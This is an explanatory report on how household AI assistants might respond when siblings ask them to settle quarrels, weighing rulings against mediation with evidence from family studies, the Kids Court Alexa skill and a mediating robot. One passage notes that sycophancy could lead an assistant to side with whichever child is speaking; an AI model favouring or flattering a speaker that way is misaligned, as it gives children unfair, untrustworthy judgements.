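# How household AI should act when children ask it to settle disputes

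## When children ask a household device who is right

Many homes now have a conversational assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Children may use it through a smart speaker, a chatbot on a tablet, a companion app, a talking toy or a small robot. They ask it for jokes, stories and help with homework, and sometimes to settle an argument. Suppose Maya, who is nine, and her brother Leo, who is six, both want the family tablet before dinner. Leo thinks it is his turn because Maya had it after school. Maya says that doesn't count because she was using it for homework. Their father is upstairs, so Leo asks the speaker on the kitchen counter whose turn it is.

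The assistant has heard only a sentence or two, perhaps from just one of the children, and may not know whether the family has a rule about homework. Its response, or lack of one, will affect who gets the tablet and may affect how the children handle their next quarrel.

### Four possible responses

The assistant could make a ruling by announcing that it is Leo's turn. When a third party decides who is right or who gets what, conflict specialists call it arbitration.

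The assistant could instead ask each child what they want and why, and then ask them both for a way to divide the half hour before dinner. This is mediation, in which the third party guides the conversation and the children choose the solution. An assistant that suggests ten minutes each is still mediating if the children are free to turn the idea down, but it is making a ruling if it starts a timer and names who goes first.

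Handing over means that the assistant declines to decide and sends the dispute to a parent or another responsible adult. Telling Leo to ask his father would be enough. A child can also use a speaker to reach a parent who is out of the house. Mitra (2026) explains in *8 Alexa Commands You Should Try If You Have Kids At Home* that a child can say "Alexa, call Mom" once a parent has saved the contact and granted the permissions. Whether an assistant should ever start such a call itself is a harder question.

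Finally, the assistant can stay out of the dispute and call nobody. It might reply that this is for the two of them to work out, or just keep playing music.

Parents face the same choice. Siddiqui and Ross (2004), in *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention*, report from observations of families that parents usually intervene from a position of authority, suggesting resolutions and trying to settle the issue themselves, and rarely give children a structure for working it out. A child who asks a speaker for a verdict is therefore asking for the sort of help children usually get.

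### Five kinds of dispute

The right response probably depends on what the children are arguing about. The disputes that might reach a device fall into five kinds.

| Kind of dispute | What a child might ask | What a good answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or a game rule | "Can you castle if your king was in check before?" | Information that anyone can look up |
| A turn or a thing to share | "Whose turn is it on the tablet?" | What happened earlier, and the family's own rules |
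| Who did what | "Who knocked over my tower?" | Evidence about an event the assistant probably did not observe |
| Hurt or threat | "He hit me. Can you tell him to stop?" | Whether a child is safe now |
| A complaint against a parent's decision | "Mum says no screens until Saturday. Is that fair?" | The parent's reasons, and how far an assistant should judge them |

Real quarrels do not always stay within one kind of dispute. *Children's Conflict Scripts* (Perlman, 1997), a doctoral thesis on siblings aged about two and four, gives the example of a younger child who grabs a toy witch from an older one, who protests, "Don't, that's mine". This is a dispute over a thing, but the older child is also making a claim of fact about who owns the witch, and one shove would make it a dispute about hurt. An assistant that treats the first sentence it hears as the whole dispute may misjudge what kind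 of dispute it is.

Hurt needs its own row because ordinary squabbling and abuse call for different reactions. The University of New Hampshire's *Sibling Rivalry & Conflict* describes conflict between siblings as normal and mostly mild, and warns against confusing it with aggression or abuse. Few sibling conflicts seem to be physical. Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999), in *Parental Responses to Sibling Conflict*, recorded siblings aged roughly three to nine at home and classed about one conflict in sixteen as physical. But they worked from sound alone and counted a conflict as physical only when a child said something to show it, such as "Mom, Brian just hit me!" They would have missed a silent pinch, as would a smart speaker.

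When a child complains about a parent, unlike in other disputes, the opponent is the adult who would normally settle things. The child may want an ally more than a judge. ZN.ua's *AI Is Becoming a Third Parent for Millions of Families in the US* (2026, in Ukrainian), which summarises a Business Insider report, relays experts' warning that children have learned to manipulate family chatbots to persuade their parents. This account is second-hand and gives no numbers, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than that it is common.

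### How often siblings quarrel

Young siblings quarrel several times an hour. If they took even a small fraction of those quarrels to a device, they would be asking it to settle disputes regularly.

Researchers often repeat a figure of 7.65 sibling disputes an hour for children aged two to four, with an average of 10.69 moves back and forth in each. It comes from a review, *The Essential Ingredients of Successful Sibling Relationships* (Kramer, 2010), which takes the number from *If-Then Contingencies in Children's Sibling Conflicts* (Perlman and Ross, 2005). Perlman's thesis almost certainly describes the fieldwork behind it, since it covers the same subject and age groups.

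Observers in that project visited 40 white, middle-class, English-speaking families, each with two parents and two children, for six 90-minute sessions per family. They recorded the children on one track of an audiotape and described what the children were doing on the other. Families could not have television, video games or visitors during the sessions, and both children had to stay in the same room. A conflict began when one child responded to the other's action with protest, resistance or retaliation, so a single shout over a snatched toy counted. It ended after a full minute without further opposition.

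The 7.65 figure is probably high even for this age. Perlman needed children with a good number of conflict exchanges for the main analysis, and so selected the more quarrelsome ones. The 14 families in which both children qualified had 7.55 conflicts an hour, the 10 with one qualifying child had 6.52, and the other 16 had 5.09. The average across all 40 families was about 6.3.

For older children the rate looks lower still, at least in the usual source. Kramer writes that siblings between three and nine quarrel at "comparable rates", and cites the 1999 study. But in that study, Kramer and colleagues counted about 2.6 conflicts per 45-minute session, or roughly 3.5 an hour. Some of the difference must come from the definition. They required at least three turns of mutual opposition, so a grab and one protest did not qualify, and they treated a conflict as over after 30 seconds without opposition.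 On the other hand, they visited in the late afternoon, when children are often tired and hungry, because quarrels were more likely then, so the hourly rate can't be extrapolated to the whole day.

In one study of sibling conflict, 88 pairs of children wore colourful suspenders with hidden microphones while a parent in another room listened through a loudspeaker and responded as usual. The arrangement resembles a home with a smart speaker. Conflicts lasted about 45 seconds on average, ranging from 3 seconds to 6 minutes, and parents who stepped in did so after about 28 seconds. An assistant that asked each child for a full account would often still be asking questions after the quarrel had ended by itself.

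These were real quarrels, and the only third parties were human. The three-to-nine group is the more useful of the two for the question of devices, since a two-year-old will struggle to explain a dispute to a smart speaker.

### Do children take their disputes to devices?

Children do ask household devices to settle disputes, and press reports of it are almost as old as the devices. In March 2017, Rosenwald wrote in the Washington Post article *Millions of kids are being shaped by know-it-all voice assistants* that children were "eagerly co-opting the gadgets to settle dinner table disputes". The article does not describe a particular dinner table dispute. In its closest example, children had begun to ask the speaker for the temperature instead of asking a parent, and they accepted the answer without question, which ended fights over how cold it would be and what to wear.

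In that example, the speaker can supply the temperature, but a parent decides whether the child needs a coat. The child can only use the number to argue. Allison Druin, a researcher on children and technology, told Rosenwald that such devices had "factual intelligence" but lacked emotional intelligence. This fairly described which disputes the speakers of 2017 could usefully handle. Developers soon became more ambitious. For instance, Kids Court, an add-on program for Alexa, lets children bring it their quarrels.

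A smart speaker can also start arguments. For *Parenting with Alexa*, Beneteau, Boone, Wu and colleagues gave ten families a speaker each for four weeks, interviewed them before and after, and recorded what parents and children said to it at home. They report that the speaker caused occasional conflict, although parents also used it for their own parenting goals. When children ask an assistant whose turn it is, they may be arguing over who gets to use the assistant.

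Newer assistants can discuss almost anything, and children have noticed. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes a Swedish experiment in which six- and eight-year-olds turned to ChatGPT more often than to their parent for questions about understanding another person. But the researchers supplied the questions, and none of the children was fighting with a sibling at the time.

The best recent figures on what children ask for come from *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. It draws on a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and March 2026. The report separates assistants marketed for practical tasks, such as ChatGPT, from companions marketed for friendship and emotional support, such as Character.AI. Of the children surveyed, 78% had used an assistant at some time and 8%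 had used a companion. Among the 10- to 12-year-olds, 64% had used an assistant.

Of the 1,539 children who had used either sort, 54% had done so for personal or social reasons:

- 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation, which is about a quarter of all the children in the survey;
- 22% had chatted about their feelings or challenges;
- 17% had used the tool to hang out or to chat about their interests.

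In Herbert and colleagues' survey, older teenagers asked for advice about a situation more often than the youngest group did (38% against 29%). The survey's list of uses has no item for disputes, so "a situation" could mean a quarrel with a sister, a bad grade or a lost phone. The survey also left out home assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which siblings are likely to share. The children answered for themselves, but an online panel recruited them through a parent, so the percentages are estimates for children in families like those on the panel.

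The studies also cover different ages. Observers have counted sibling quarrels mainly among children under ten, while the Australian survey starts at ten. Nobody seems to have counted how often children of any age ask an assistant to settle a dispute, or which of the five kinds of dispute they bring. Records that would allow a partial count may well exist, since Amazon lets parents review specific voice interactions between a child and Alexa.

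### What the products offer in late 2026

Amazon's newer assistant, Alexa+, uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026), it reached users across the United States in February 2026 after almost a year of early access. Amazon also sells Kids+, a subscription with books, games, videos and audio for children aged 3 to 12. On Alexa+ a child can suggest characters and hear a story about them. Parents use a dashboard to create profiles for up to four children, set time limits and monitor activity. Amazon also makes an Echo speaker for children, and ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* describes its responses as age-appropriate. A child cannot switch off the speaker's Kids mode without the parent's login.

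Google's equivalent is Gemini for Home, which replaces the older Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Google opened it to children with supervised accounts in March 2026. Its head of product, Anish Kattukaran, gave spelling help and a quick joke as examples of what children might want from it, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Adds Spanish Support and Launches in Mexico* (2026). Google tells parents how to teach a shared device to recognise a child's voice, which might help it tell Leo from Maya. On Google Assistant, parents can also restrict answers to family-friendly ones and basic requests such as weather and maths. That setting would presumably let through a question about the temperature, but Google does not explain what happens to a question about whose turn it is.

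Some of these features are relevant to the four responses, mostly to handing over. A child can call a parent through Alexa, and a parent can review the child's conversations afterwards, though by then the dispute will be over. But neither Amazon nor Google tells parents in its product descriptions how its assistant responds when two children ask it to decide between them. To find out, parents have to test it themselves, and if the assistant uses a language model, its answer may change with the wording of the question. Parents also can't assume that an AI toy will respond the way a speaker does.

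The closest either company comes to advice on this is a general caution that Google emailed to parents in 2025, as it prepared to open its Gemini app to children under 13. The email said that Gemini can make mistakes and that parents should help their children think critically about its responses. 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025) reports that it also asked parents to remind the child that Gemini "isn't human" and cannot think for itself. This is sensible advice, but it relies on a parent having already given the reminder and a six-year-old remembering it when the speaker has just told him that the tablet is his.

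## The case for giving a ruling

If the speaker on the counter told Leo it was his turn, the argument might end before his father reached the kitchen. An assistant can give a ruling immediately and at any hour. It has no favourite child, it can apply the same rule each time, and its answer gives the children a reason to stop arguing. Research on families supports parts of this case, though nearly all of it is about human parents. It can therefore show where parents fall short but not whether an assistant would do better.

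### Quarrels that no adult settles

Perozynski and Kramer (1999) found that parents' most common response to their children's quarrels was to do nothing, even though mothers and fathers rated both child-centred and controlling responses as more effective. Ross and Martin (1995), in *The Development of Aggression within Sibling Conflict*, observed 40 families when the children were about two and a half and four and a half, and again two years later. Parents responded to only half of the physical aggression, and were more likely to respond if the victim had cried.

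When no adult steps in, the older child often gets their way. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier observations of four-year-olds with two-year-old siblings, in which the children broke rules of fairness and the older ones dominated if parents stayed out. If the speaker declines to settle the dispute over the tablet, Maya may well settle it herself. This is probably the best argument for an assistant that decides, because it only has to be fairer than a nine-year-old who wants the tablet.

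But the children also have to obey the ruling. A parent who says it is Leo's turn can take the tablet from Maya, but a smart speaker can't.

### A judge with no favourite

In *Family Members as Third Parties in Dyadic Family Conflict*, researchers observed disputes at family dinners and found that family members who joined in took a side about half the time. They were also about as likely to try to keep the conflict going as to end it.

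Parents also have more general leanings. Reynolds (2025), in *What makes a 'favourite' child*, describes Alexander Jensen and McKell Jorgensen-Wells' meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Parents reported slightly favouring daughters, and more conscientious and agreeable children also got slightly better treatment. Older siblings were treated more favourably in autonomy and control. The analysis covered 19,469 people, according to Neuroscience News' *Decoding Favoritism*, but their average age was nearly 20, and it measured how parents treat their children in general. Parents may be more even-handed when their children fight. *Sibling aggression*, a study of 39 families, found that when the children were two and a half and four and a half, parents' responses to aggression depended relatively little on the children's sex. An assistant with no favourite might therefore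 correct less bias than its supporters expect.

In *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, twins reported more partiality from both parents than their mothers reported. A child who already suspects favouritism may prefer a judge from outside the family, even if the parent would have been fair. Parents may also prefer an outside judge, since it saves them from choosing between their children. One teenager wanted AI help so that her father would not have to take sides.

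Children distinguish unequal treatment from unfair treatment. In *Children's Perceptions of the Fairness of Parental Preferential Treatment*, Kowal, Kramer and colleagues (2002) interviewed 135 pairs of siblings, averaging about 12 and 15 years old, separately at home. They asked who received more of each parent's affection and who received more control, which included blame and punishment, and then whether each difference was fair. The children reported equal treatment on 62% of the items, a small difference on 30% and a large difference on 8%. Children who thought the differences were fair had higher self-esteem, and their mothers reported that they had fewer problems such as depression and withdrawal. The families were all white, with married parents, and the study can't show whether feeling fairly treated made children happier or whether happier children were more likely to feel fairly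 treated.

*Perceived parental differential treatment and internet addiction among Chinese adolescents* cites an earlier finding that about a third of children perceived differential treatment, and that 75% of those children did not consider it unfair. In research that Kowal and colleagues review, children justified such differences by pointing to age, needs and personal qualities. An assistant that ignores all these factors to treat everyone alike could give an impartial ruling that still seems unfair to both children.

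Kowal and colleagues found that only 46% of sibling pairs agreed on which of them, if either, received more affection from their mother, and 38.5% agreed about their father. If siblings who have lived together for a decade see their parents so differently, they could easily disagree about whether a smart speaker is biased.

An assistant has no favourite child, but sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter a user without good reason, can lead it to favour whoever is speaking to it. It can also understand some people better than others. In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of children who use smart speakers at home, some children noticed that the speaker seemed to understand their parents better than them. If the same were true of older and younger siblings, an older child would have an advantage over a younger one, regardless of who had the better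 argument.

### The same rule every time

A consistent rule could prevent some quarrels. In *Aggression and Violence Between Siblings*, Felson (1983) tested the idea that siblings fight over things and chores because it is often unclear who owns what and who has to do what. On this view, a family that tells its assistant "Leo has the tablet on even dates" has removed one cause of fighting, and the assistant can apply the rule by checking the date.

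But Felson's explanation also suggests that a judge who is always available could cause quarrels. Younger siblings are more willing to challenge a stronger brother or sister when they expect a parent to step in. Leo might grab the tablet more readily if he knew the speaker would listen to his side. But he might be right to want it, and a quieter house is not obviously better if Maya always wins.

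Stepping in does not always shorten quarrels. *Mediation as a Method of Parent Intervention* describes a study in which more frequent involvement by mothers was associated with longer conflicts and more physical aggression, but also with more mature behaviour, such as giving reasons and referring to social rules. Mothers may have been drawn into the worst fights, so the study doesn't show that they made things worse, but it does make it hard to assume that a third party will end a quarrel by stepping in.

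### A session with Judge Lexy

The best-known assistant that gave rulings was Kids Court, a free Alexa "skill", or add-on, that became popular in 2018. Its designer, Adva Levin, was a content writer who had founded Pretzel Labs, a studio for children's voice games, the year before. She had seen how much children's fighting wore parents down and, according to an Amazon profile of her, wanted a skill that could arbitrate the fights calmly while amusing and perhaps educating the children. She laid out the conversation as a decision tree in Storyline, a tool for building Alexa skills without code.

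A session began when someone said, "Alexa, open Kids Court." Warkentin's description of the skill for parents on Tinybeans mentions a bugle call and a rapping gavel. Judge Lexy, the skill's voice, then explained how a trial works. One child was the prosecutor and the other the defendant, and children could ask what those words meant, according to Beebom's *There’s an Alexa Skill That Can Help You Settle Your Kids’ Fights*. Each side made a statement, and Lexy called for witnesses and evidence.

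The skill listened for keywords and phrases rather than following the whole argument, and these affected both its next step and its ruling, according to GearBrain's *Review of Kids Court*. The reviewer found it "quite robust" but "a bit mysterious" in how it chose its questions and decided guilt. At the end, Lexy gave a verdict and a silly penalty for the loser, such as trying to do a handstand. A child who was still unhappy could appeal, apparently online, since RF Generation gives a web address for appeals and for suggesting new verdicts.

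Children without a case of their own could listen to earlier ones and guess who had won. In a later version, they could judge other children's cases once a day for free, according to Amazon, or buy a "Supreme Court" pack and judge as many as they liked.

Kids Court won the $20,000 grand prize in Amazon's contest for children's skills, plus $5,000 for reaching the final. A panel from industry, non-profits and academia chose it. Children and parents voted on a separate prize, which went to a game where children exercise by pretending to be animals. Amazon's *Announcing the Winners of the Alexa Skills Challenge* quotes Levin's description of Lexy as "an objective, quirky judge". Amazon's *Alexa Champions* lists Kids Court among the top 25 skills of 2018.

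It is unclear whether Kids Court still runs. Storyline announced in 2018 that it would host existing skills but allow no more edits after the end of the year, as *Story Shake-up* reported. Its successor, Invocable, closed in 2019 and helped its users move to Voiceflow, according to *Invocable is Shutting Down* (2019). Voiceflow stopped hosting Alexa skills in October 2024, and its *Sunset Announcement* warned that the skills it managed would stop working. Levin may have moved Kids Court elsewhere before then. But Pretzel Labs stopped operating in May 2023, according to the company database Startupim, so probably no one has maintained the skill since.

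### What the verdicts were worth

Kids Court had a judge who was always available, had no favourite and reached a decision, which is most of what the case for rulings promises. But the decision was not based on the merits. Amazon's own profile of Levin calls Lexy's pronouncements "somewhat arbitrary", and GearBrain found "no critical judgement about how to solve a squabble equitably". Lexy could not tell from a keyword who took the toy. If the verdict was arbitrary, having no favourite meant only that Maya and Leo were equally likely to be wrongly ruled against.

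The Kids Court skill had ruled on more than 7,000 disputes by the time GearBrain reviewed it, when it was still a finalist for the prize. People were clearly willing to try it, though some of those disputes may have come from adults testing it or from couples arguing for fun, a use the review recommends. GearBrain also noted that there was "no word" on whether the penalties had helped anyone feel fairly treated.

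No published study appears to have yet measured whether children who used Kids Court felt fairly treated or fought less afterwards. The claim that they often ended up laughing and forgetting the quarrel comes from Amazon's profile, which was also promoting Alexa to developers.

Levin would probably reply that the verdict was never the purpose. "Most fights aren't really about your sister stealing your clothes," she told Amazon. She thought children mainly wanted to be heard, so she designed a game in which each had to listen patiently to the other before they both laughed at the result. According to Warkentin, she also hoped they would learn to explain their problems clearly and take responsibility for what they had done. GearBrain thought the skill eased tension without really resolving problems, but still called it "strangely effective".

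This is a reasonable defence of Kids Court, but a weaker defence of rulings. If taking turns to speak is what helps, an assistant could keep that part and leave out the judge, or flip a coin at the end. But the promise of a verdict may be what persuades a furious six-year-old to sit through his sister's statement. A simple experiment could help separate the effect of turn-taking from that of the promised verdict. Researchers would give half the families a version that stops just before the verdict, then ask the children in both groups whether they were treated fairly and count their quarrels over the next few weeks.

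The jokes may also become less funny as a family holds more trials. Levin said that Kids Court relied heavily on fresh content, and she added verdicts and cases that children suggested.

Still, the silliness protected children from the skill's mistakes. An innocent child who had to attempt a handstand lost very little, and everyone could tell that the court was a game. A newer assistant might explain calmly and sensibly why it blames Maya. It could have as little evidence as Lexy did, but the children would have less reason to treat its ruling as a joke.

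### Ruling on a fact and ruling on blame

When an assistant rules on a fact, such as whether a game allows a move, the children can check the answer. Ruling on blame takes much more information. To find Maya guilty of knocking over Leo's tower, a judge has to know that she made it fall, that this broke a rule in their home, and that she had no good excuse. A parent may have told the assistant the rule, but it may have no information about the other two points.

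Rulings on facts and game rules are the easiest to defend. Most of the children interviewed for *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* said that their smart speakers answered quickly and were usually correct, although others described misheard words and the wrong songs. If Leo asks whether he can castle in chess after his king has been in check, the answer is yes, as long as the king and the rook have not moved and the other conditions are met. Delaying that answer to start a discussion would be annoying. But if Maya insists that Leo's king moved three turns ago, they are arguing about what happened, and the assistant should not pretend that the rulebook settles it. The official rule may also not settle the dispute if the family has agreed to play by house rules.

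Disputes over turns are harder. The assistant can defend a ruling when a parent has set a clear rule and there is a record to apply it to, such as a rota or a timer. In the argument over the tablet, even a perfect record could show only that Maya had used it for forty minutes after school, not whether homework counts as a turn. Only the family can decide that, so an assistant that ruled on it would be making up a family rule.

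Rulings on who did what are the hardest to defend because the assistant usually has only the children's word, yet a mock trial calls for that kind of ruling. The assistant could truthfully say, "I don't know who knocked it over." If Lexy had said that, there would have been no game, but a child who is really upset may need honesty more than entertainment.

When a child reports being hit, the assistant can say "no hitting" without deciding who is to blame, because the rule is right whoever started it. In Ross and Martin's observations, parents had to intervene for the way a fight ended to show the children that physical aggression was unacceptable, and most of the responses from parents and victims were simple commands to stop. An assistant could give such a command at once, although nobody has shown that children would learn the same thing from a smart speaker. It should not try to find out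 who hit first while one child may still be in danger.

The assistant has the least information to judge by when a child complains about a parent. According to Amazon's description, the later version of Kids Court let children take "naughty friends, siblings or parents" before Judge Lexy. This was harmless enough when the sentence was something playful, like a handstand. But if Leo seriously asks whether it is fair that he can't have screens until Saturday, the answer depends on his mother's reasons, and the assistant may have heard only his side. It can tell him what day it is, but if it said his mother was being unfair, it would be blaming her before she had a chance to speak.

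## The case for helping children reach their own agreement

The simplest argument for mediation is that only the family can decide whether Maya's homework counted as a turn on the tablet, and Maya and Leo are half of that family. They already have most of the information a judge would need, so the assistant only has to help them tell each other what they know and want, rather than find out who is right. Its mistakes should also do less damage, because if it misunderstands Maya, she can correct it before she agrees to anything, whereas she could only complain after losing a ruling.

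Supporters also hope that children who reach an agreement with help will learn to do it alone. Researchers have tested these ideas in families, with parents as mediators. They found clear changes in how children talk about a quarrel, but weaker evidence that they quarrel less. Researchers have done far less testing with machines as mediators.

### The four stages

Siddiqui and Ross taught mothers a version of the procedure that professional mediators use in divorces and workplace disputes. It has four stages:

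1. The mediator explains that they will help but won't solve the problem or take sides. The children agree to ground rules, such as no interrupting, no name-calling and no blaming.
2. Each child describes the dispute in turn. The mediator asks questions, sums up each account, points out what the children have in common and names the issue they still have to resolve.
3. The mediator asks about the children's goals, reasons and feelings. Each child might repeat the other's points, or say how they would have felt in the other's place.
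4. The children suggest solutions. The mediator tests these with "what if" questions, adds the answers to the agreement and checks that both children accept it.

If the children are too upset or keep breaking the rules, the mediator stops and tries again later. Solutions come last, and waiting for them is probably the hardest part for a busy adult, who can often think of one immediately.

Suppose the speaker in Maya and Leo's kitchen followed these stages. Leo has just asked whose turn it is. The assistant says it can't decide that but can help them work it out if they both want to. The rules are that one person talks at a time and nobody calls anybody names. Leo says OK. Maya sighs and says fine.

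The assistant asks Leo what he wants and why. He says he wants to finish building his zoo, and that Maya has already had the tablet for ages. The assistant repeats this back to him and then asks Maya. She wants to watch a video that her friends will be talking about tomorrow, and she says the time she spent doing fractions shouldn't count as a turn.

"So you both want to do something fun before dinner," the assistant says, "and you disagree about whether homework counts as a turn." They agree that this is the problem. The assistant asks Maya how she thinks Leo feels, and she says he is annoyed because he has been waiting. Leo thinks the fractions made Maya grumpy, and she doesn't deny it.

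The assistant says, "You have half an hour. What would be all right for both of you?" Leo proposes that he have the tablet today and Maya tomorrow. Maya says tomorrow is too late for the video and offers him the second fifteen minutes. "What if dinner is early?" the assistant asks. After some grumbling, they agree that Leo goes first, because the video is short, and that Maya can finish it after dinner if she has to. The assistant checks that both are happy and offers to set a timer.

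This exchange is invented, and the children are unusually cooperative. A real child might have walked off with the tablet while his sister was talking. Leo and his sister also never settled whether homework counts as a turn, so they may have the same argument tomorrow. And they agreed to something that may not be theirs to decide. A careful assistant would have asked whether the family allows screens after dinner, because if it doesn't, their father can still undo the deal.

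### What changed when mothers mediated

Siddiqui and Ross tested the procedure with a mother and two children from each of 48 Canadian families. The older children averaged eight and a half years old and the younger ones just over five and a half. The researchers randomly chose half the mothers for a single training session of 60 to 90 minutes, in which each mother practised with a researcher who played the children. The other mothers had no training.

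For the next week, mothers in both groups reported their children's quarrels to a voicemail line. Each family then came to a laboratory, where the mother named a recurring quarrel and she and her two children tried to settle it for good. Trained mothers were to mediate, while the others did what they would normally do at home.

| | Trained mothers | Untrained mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Times a mother reported mediating during the week, on average | 2.5 | 0.4 |
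| Times she reported deciding or suggesting the outcome | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Times she reported staying out | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Laboratory discussions in which the mother's idea led to the solution | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Discussions in which the older child's idea did | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Discussions in which the younger child's idea did | 7 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The younger children gained most. Older siblings tend to argue more and take the lead, and in the untrained families only one younger child came up with the idea that settled the dispute, compared with seven in the families where the mother was trained. Nineteen of the 24 younger children in the trained group talked about feelings, but only two in the untrained group did. In the untrained group, 75% of the younger children said parents should resolve a quarrel that keeps coming back, compared with 33% in the trained group.

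The children, who had not been at the training session, also noticed a difference in their mothers' behavior. Their reports are useful because mothers who have just been trained might exaggerate how much they use what they learned. Researchers asked the children how often during the week their mother had done helpful things, such as asking what each child wanted, and unhelpful things, such as yelling. On a scale from −14 to 12, the younger children gave trained mothers an average of 4.3 and untrained mothers 0.4. The mothers' ratings of themselves hardly differed between the groups.

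Mediation did less to end the quarrels. A month later, 10 trained mothers and 14 untrained ones said the same quarrel had come back, a difference that could be due to chance. Most families reached some sort of compromise in the laboratory whether or not the mother was trained (all 24 with a trained mother and 21 of the other 24). More than three quarters of the participants in each group were satisfied with the discussion.

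Training may have changed the kind of compromise families reached. Twelve trained families and six untrained ones agreed to take each other's feelings into account and change how they behaved, rather than just dividing up what they were fighting over. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The children were also discussing a quarrel rather than having one, and they sat in a playroom with their mother's full attention. Trained families took almost eight minutes on average, compared with about five for the others. Eight minutes would use up more than a quarter of the half hour Maya and Leo are arguing over.

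### The other family trials

Smith and Ross ran a second trial in 2007, also with 48 families, and trained fathers as well as mothers. Children in the trained families compromised more often and decided more of the outcomes themselves than children whose parents intervened as usual.

A later trial followed families for longer. Researchers filmed children aged three and a half to eleven negotiating with their parents three and seven weeks after the parents' training, and without them seven months after it. Trained parents talked more about the children's emotions, blamed them less for past offences and proposed fewer solutions. Their children were more likely to ask each other for a plan, to suggest one and to talk about each other's feelings. Conflicts also ended more often with the younger child getting what he or she wanted.

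The session with the children alone is especially relevant to assistants because it tests whether children still behave better when no mediator is asking the questions. If they start asking the questions themselves, an assistant could gradually do less, rather than being needed for every quarrel. This trial gives some support to that possibility, although the children learned from a parent they lived with and were again negotiating in front of a camera.

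A smaller trial in China had more mixed results. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Mother's Mediation on Sibling Conflict Among Chinese Children*, randomly assigned mothers in 34 families to receive mediation training or no training. The first-born children averaged 12 years old and the second-born seven and a half. Trained mothers reported fewer sibling conflicts and less negative behaviour of their own when they helped to resolve them. But the mothers' records showed no significant difference between the two groups of children in positive or negative behaviour. The training may have prevented some quarrels, but it may also have changed which ones mothers thought worth reporting.

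The wider evidence is thin. Tucker and Finkelhor, in *The State of Interventions for Sibling Conflict and Aggression*, screened more than 5,330 studies and found only five that met their criteria. Two of the five were the trials by Siddiqui and Ross and by Smith and Ross, so the review does not independently support them. The five differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results. Sample sizes ranged from 20 to 95. None of the studies reported calculating beforehand how many participants it needed, and only Siddiqui and Ross clearly followed up with families.

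Tucker and Finkelhor also report effect sizes, which measure the difference between two groups relative to the variation within each group. In the trial by Siddiqui and Ross, the largest was 2.08, for trained mothers using mediation more than untrained mothers did. The smallest was 0.61, for younger children giving more reasons. The training therefore had its greatest effect on whether mothers used the mediation they had been taught, and a smaller effect on the children.

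The other three programmes in the review taught the children directly, and not necessarily during a quarrel. In one, Kennedy and Kramer gave families four weekly sessions on managing emotions and then visited them at home. Parents reported less conflict and rivalry afterwards, with small effects of 0.30 to 0.48. This might be easier for an assistant to copy than mediation, since it could practise the skills with Maya and Leo when they aren't fighting over the tablet.

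### When a compromise is the wrong answer

Mediation can be unfair to a child who is right. Suppose the family's rule is that Leo has the tablet on even dates, and today is the 14th. If the assistant asks what would be all right for both of them, it invites Maya to bargain for a turn that is already Leo's. He may accept ten minutes each because she is older and argues better, and Maya will learn that she can get tablet time by objecting to the rule.

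The assistant can avoid some of this by stating any clear rule it knows before it asks for ideas. Leo can still give up part of his turn if he wants to, but he should know that the turn is his. The assistant should also state any facts it knows before asking for ideas.

Mothers seem to have protected the younger children partly by keeping the conversation orderly. Siddiqui and Ross had not told them to support the weaker child, but the ground rules stopped interruptions and gave both children time to speak. A machine may be able to do some of this. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020), in *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, describe a robotic microphone that turned towards whoever was speaking and leaned towards the group member who had spoken least. People working on a survival puzzle then took more equal turns responding to one another. An assistant could similarly ask Leo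 a question whenever Maya had done most of the talking, if it could tell their voices apart.

An agreement can still be unfair even if each child had equal time to talk. A six-year-old may say yes because he wants the conversation to end. The check in the fourth stage is only useful if he can say no without starting again from the ground rules.

Mediation best suits disputes about sharing, which are also the source of most of the evidence. In the laboratory discussions that Siddiqui and Ross recorded, 57% of families chose a quarrel about access to something the family shared, such as the computer or the television remote, while 30% discussed one child's property and 15% teasing. The Maya and Leo case is therefore close to what researchers tested.

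An accusation that one child hit the other is not suitable for mediation. Asking a frightened child to consider how the other one feels could be cruel and could delay help. Siddiqui and Ross say researchers still need to study mediation in families at high risk of aggression. Mediation also needs both sides to be present. If a child complains that his mother has banned screens until Saturday, the assistant can help him work out what to say to her, but it can't negotiate with her if she isn't there.

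### A robot that interrupted quarrels over toys

Researchers have tried something close to machine mediation with young children. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018) had 32 pairs of children aged three to six play with a small robot called Keepon. Each pair did five activities over 50 minutes.

*How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less* (Travers, 2018) reports that the researchers gave children something to fight over by providing only one cone with the toy ice cream set and only one controller with the remote-control car. In both groups, the robot directed the session and announced when to change activities, but it responded to quarrels in only one group. This was a good comparison because every child had the excitement of meeting a robot, and only the help with conflict differed.

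When two children in the mediation group wanted the same toy, the robot whistled and said, "Stop. I see a conflict happening." It then encouraged them to tell each other what they wanted or how they felt, and asked them to think of a way for everyone to get what they wanted. If they had no plan, it offered suggestions. According to Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, the prompts followed the steps of Teaching Students to be Peacemakers, a conflict negotiation procedure. The prompts include much of what is in the four stages for parents, but are short enough for a three-year-old.

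Children in the mediation group were about four times more likely to resolve a conflict constructively. Travers lists taking turns, trading, sharing, playing together and rock-paper-scissors among the solutions they chose. Some children later went back to the robot for help and then settled their disagreements faster. "Four times more likely" may refer to odds rather than percentages, as it often does in this kind of analysis, which would make the practical difference smaller than it sounds.

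This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a machine that seems to act on its own. The operator sat in another room and received sound and pictures from a microphone in the robot's nose and cameras in its eyes. DigiKey's *Cute Little Robot Helps Children Argue Better* reports that there were two operators, who controlled everything the robot said and every movement it made. An experimenter stayed in the room with the children throughout.

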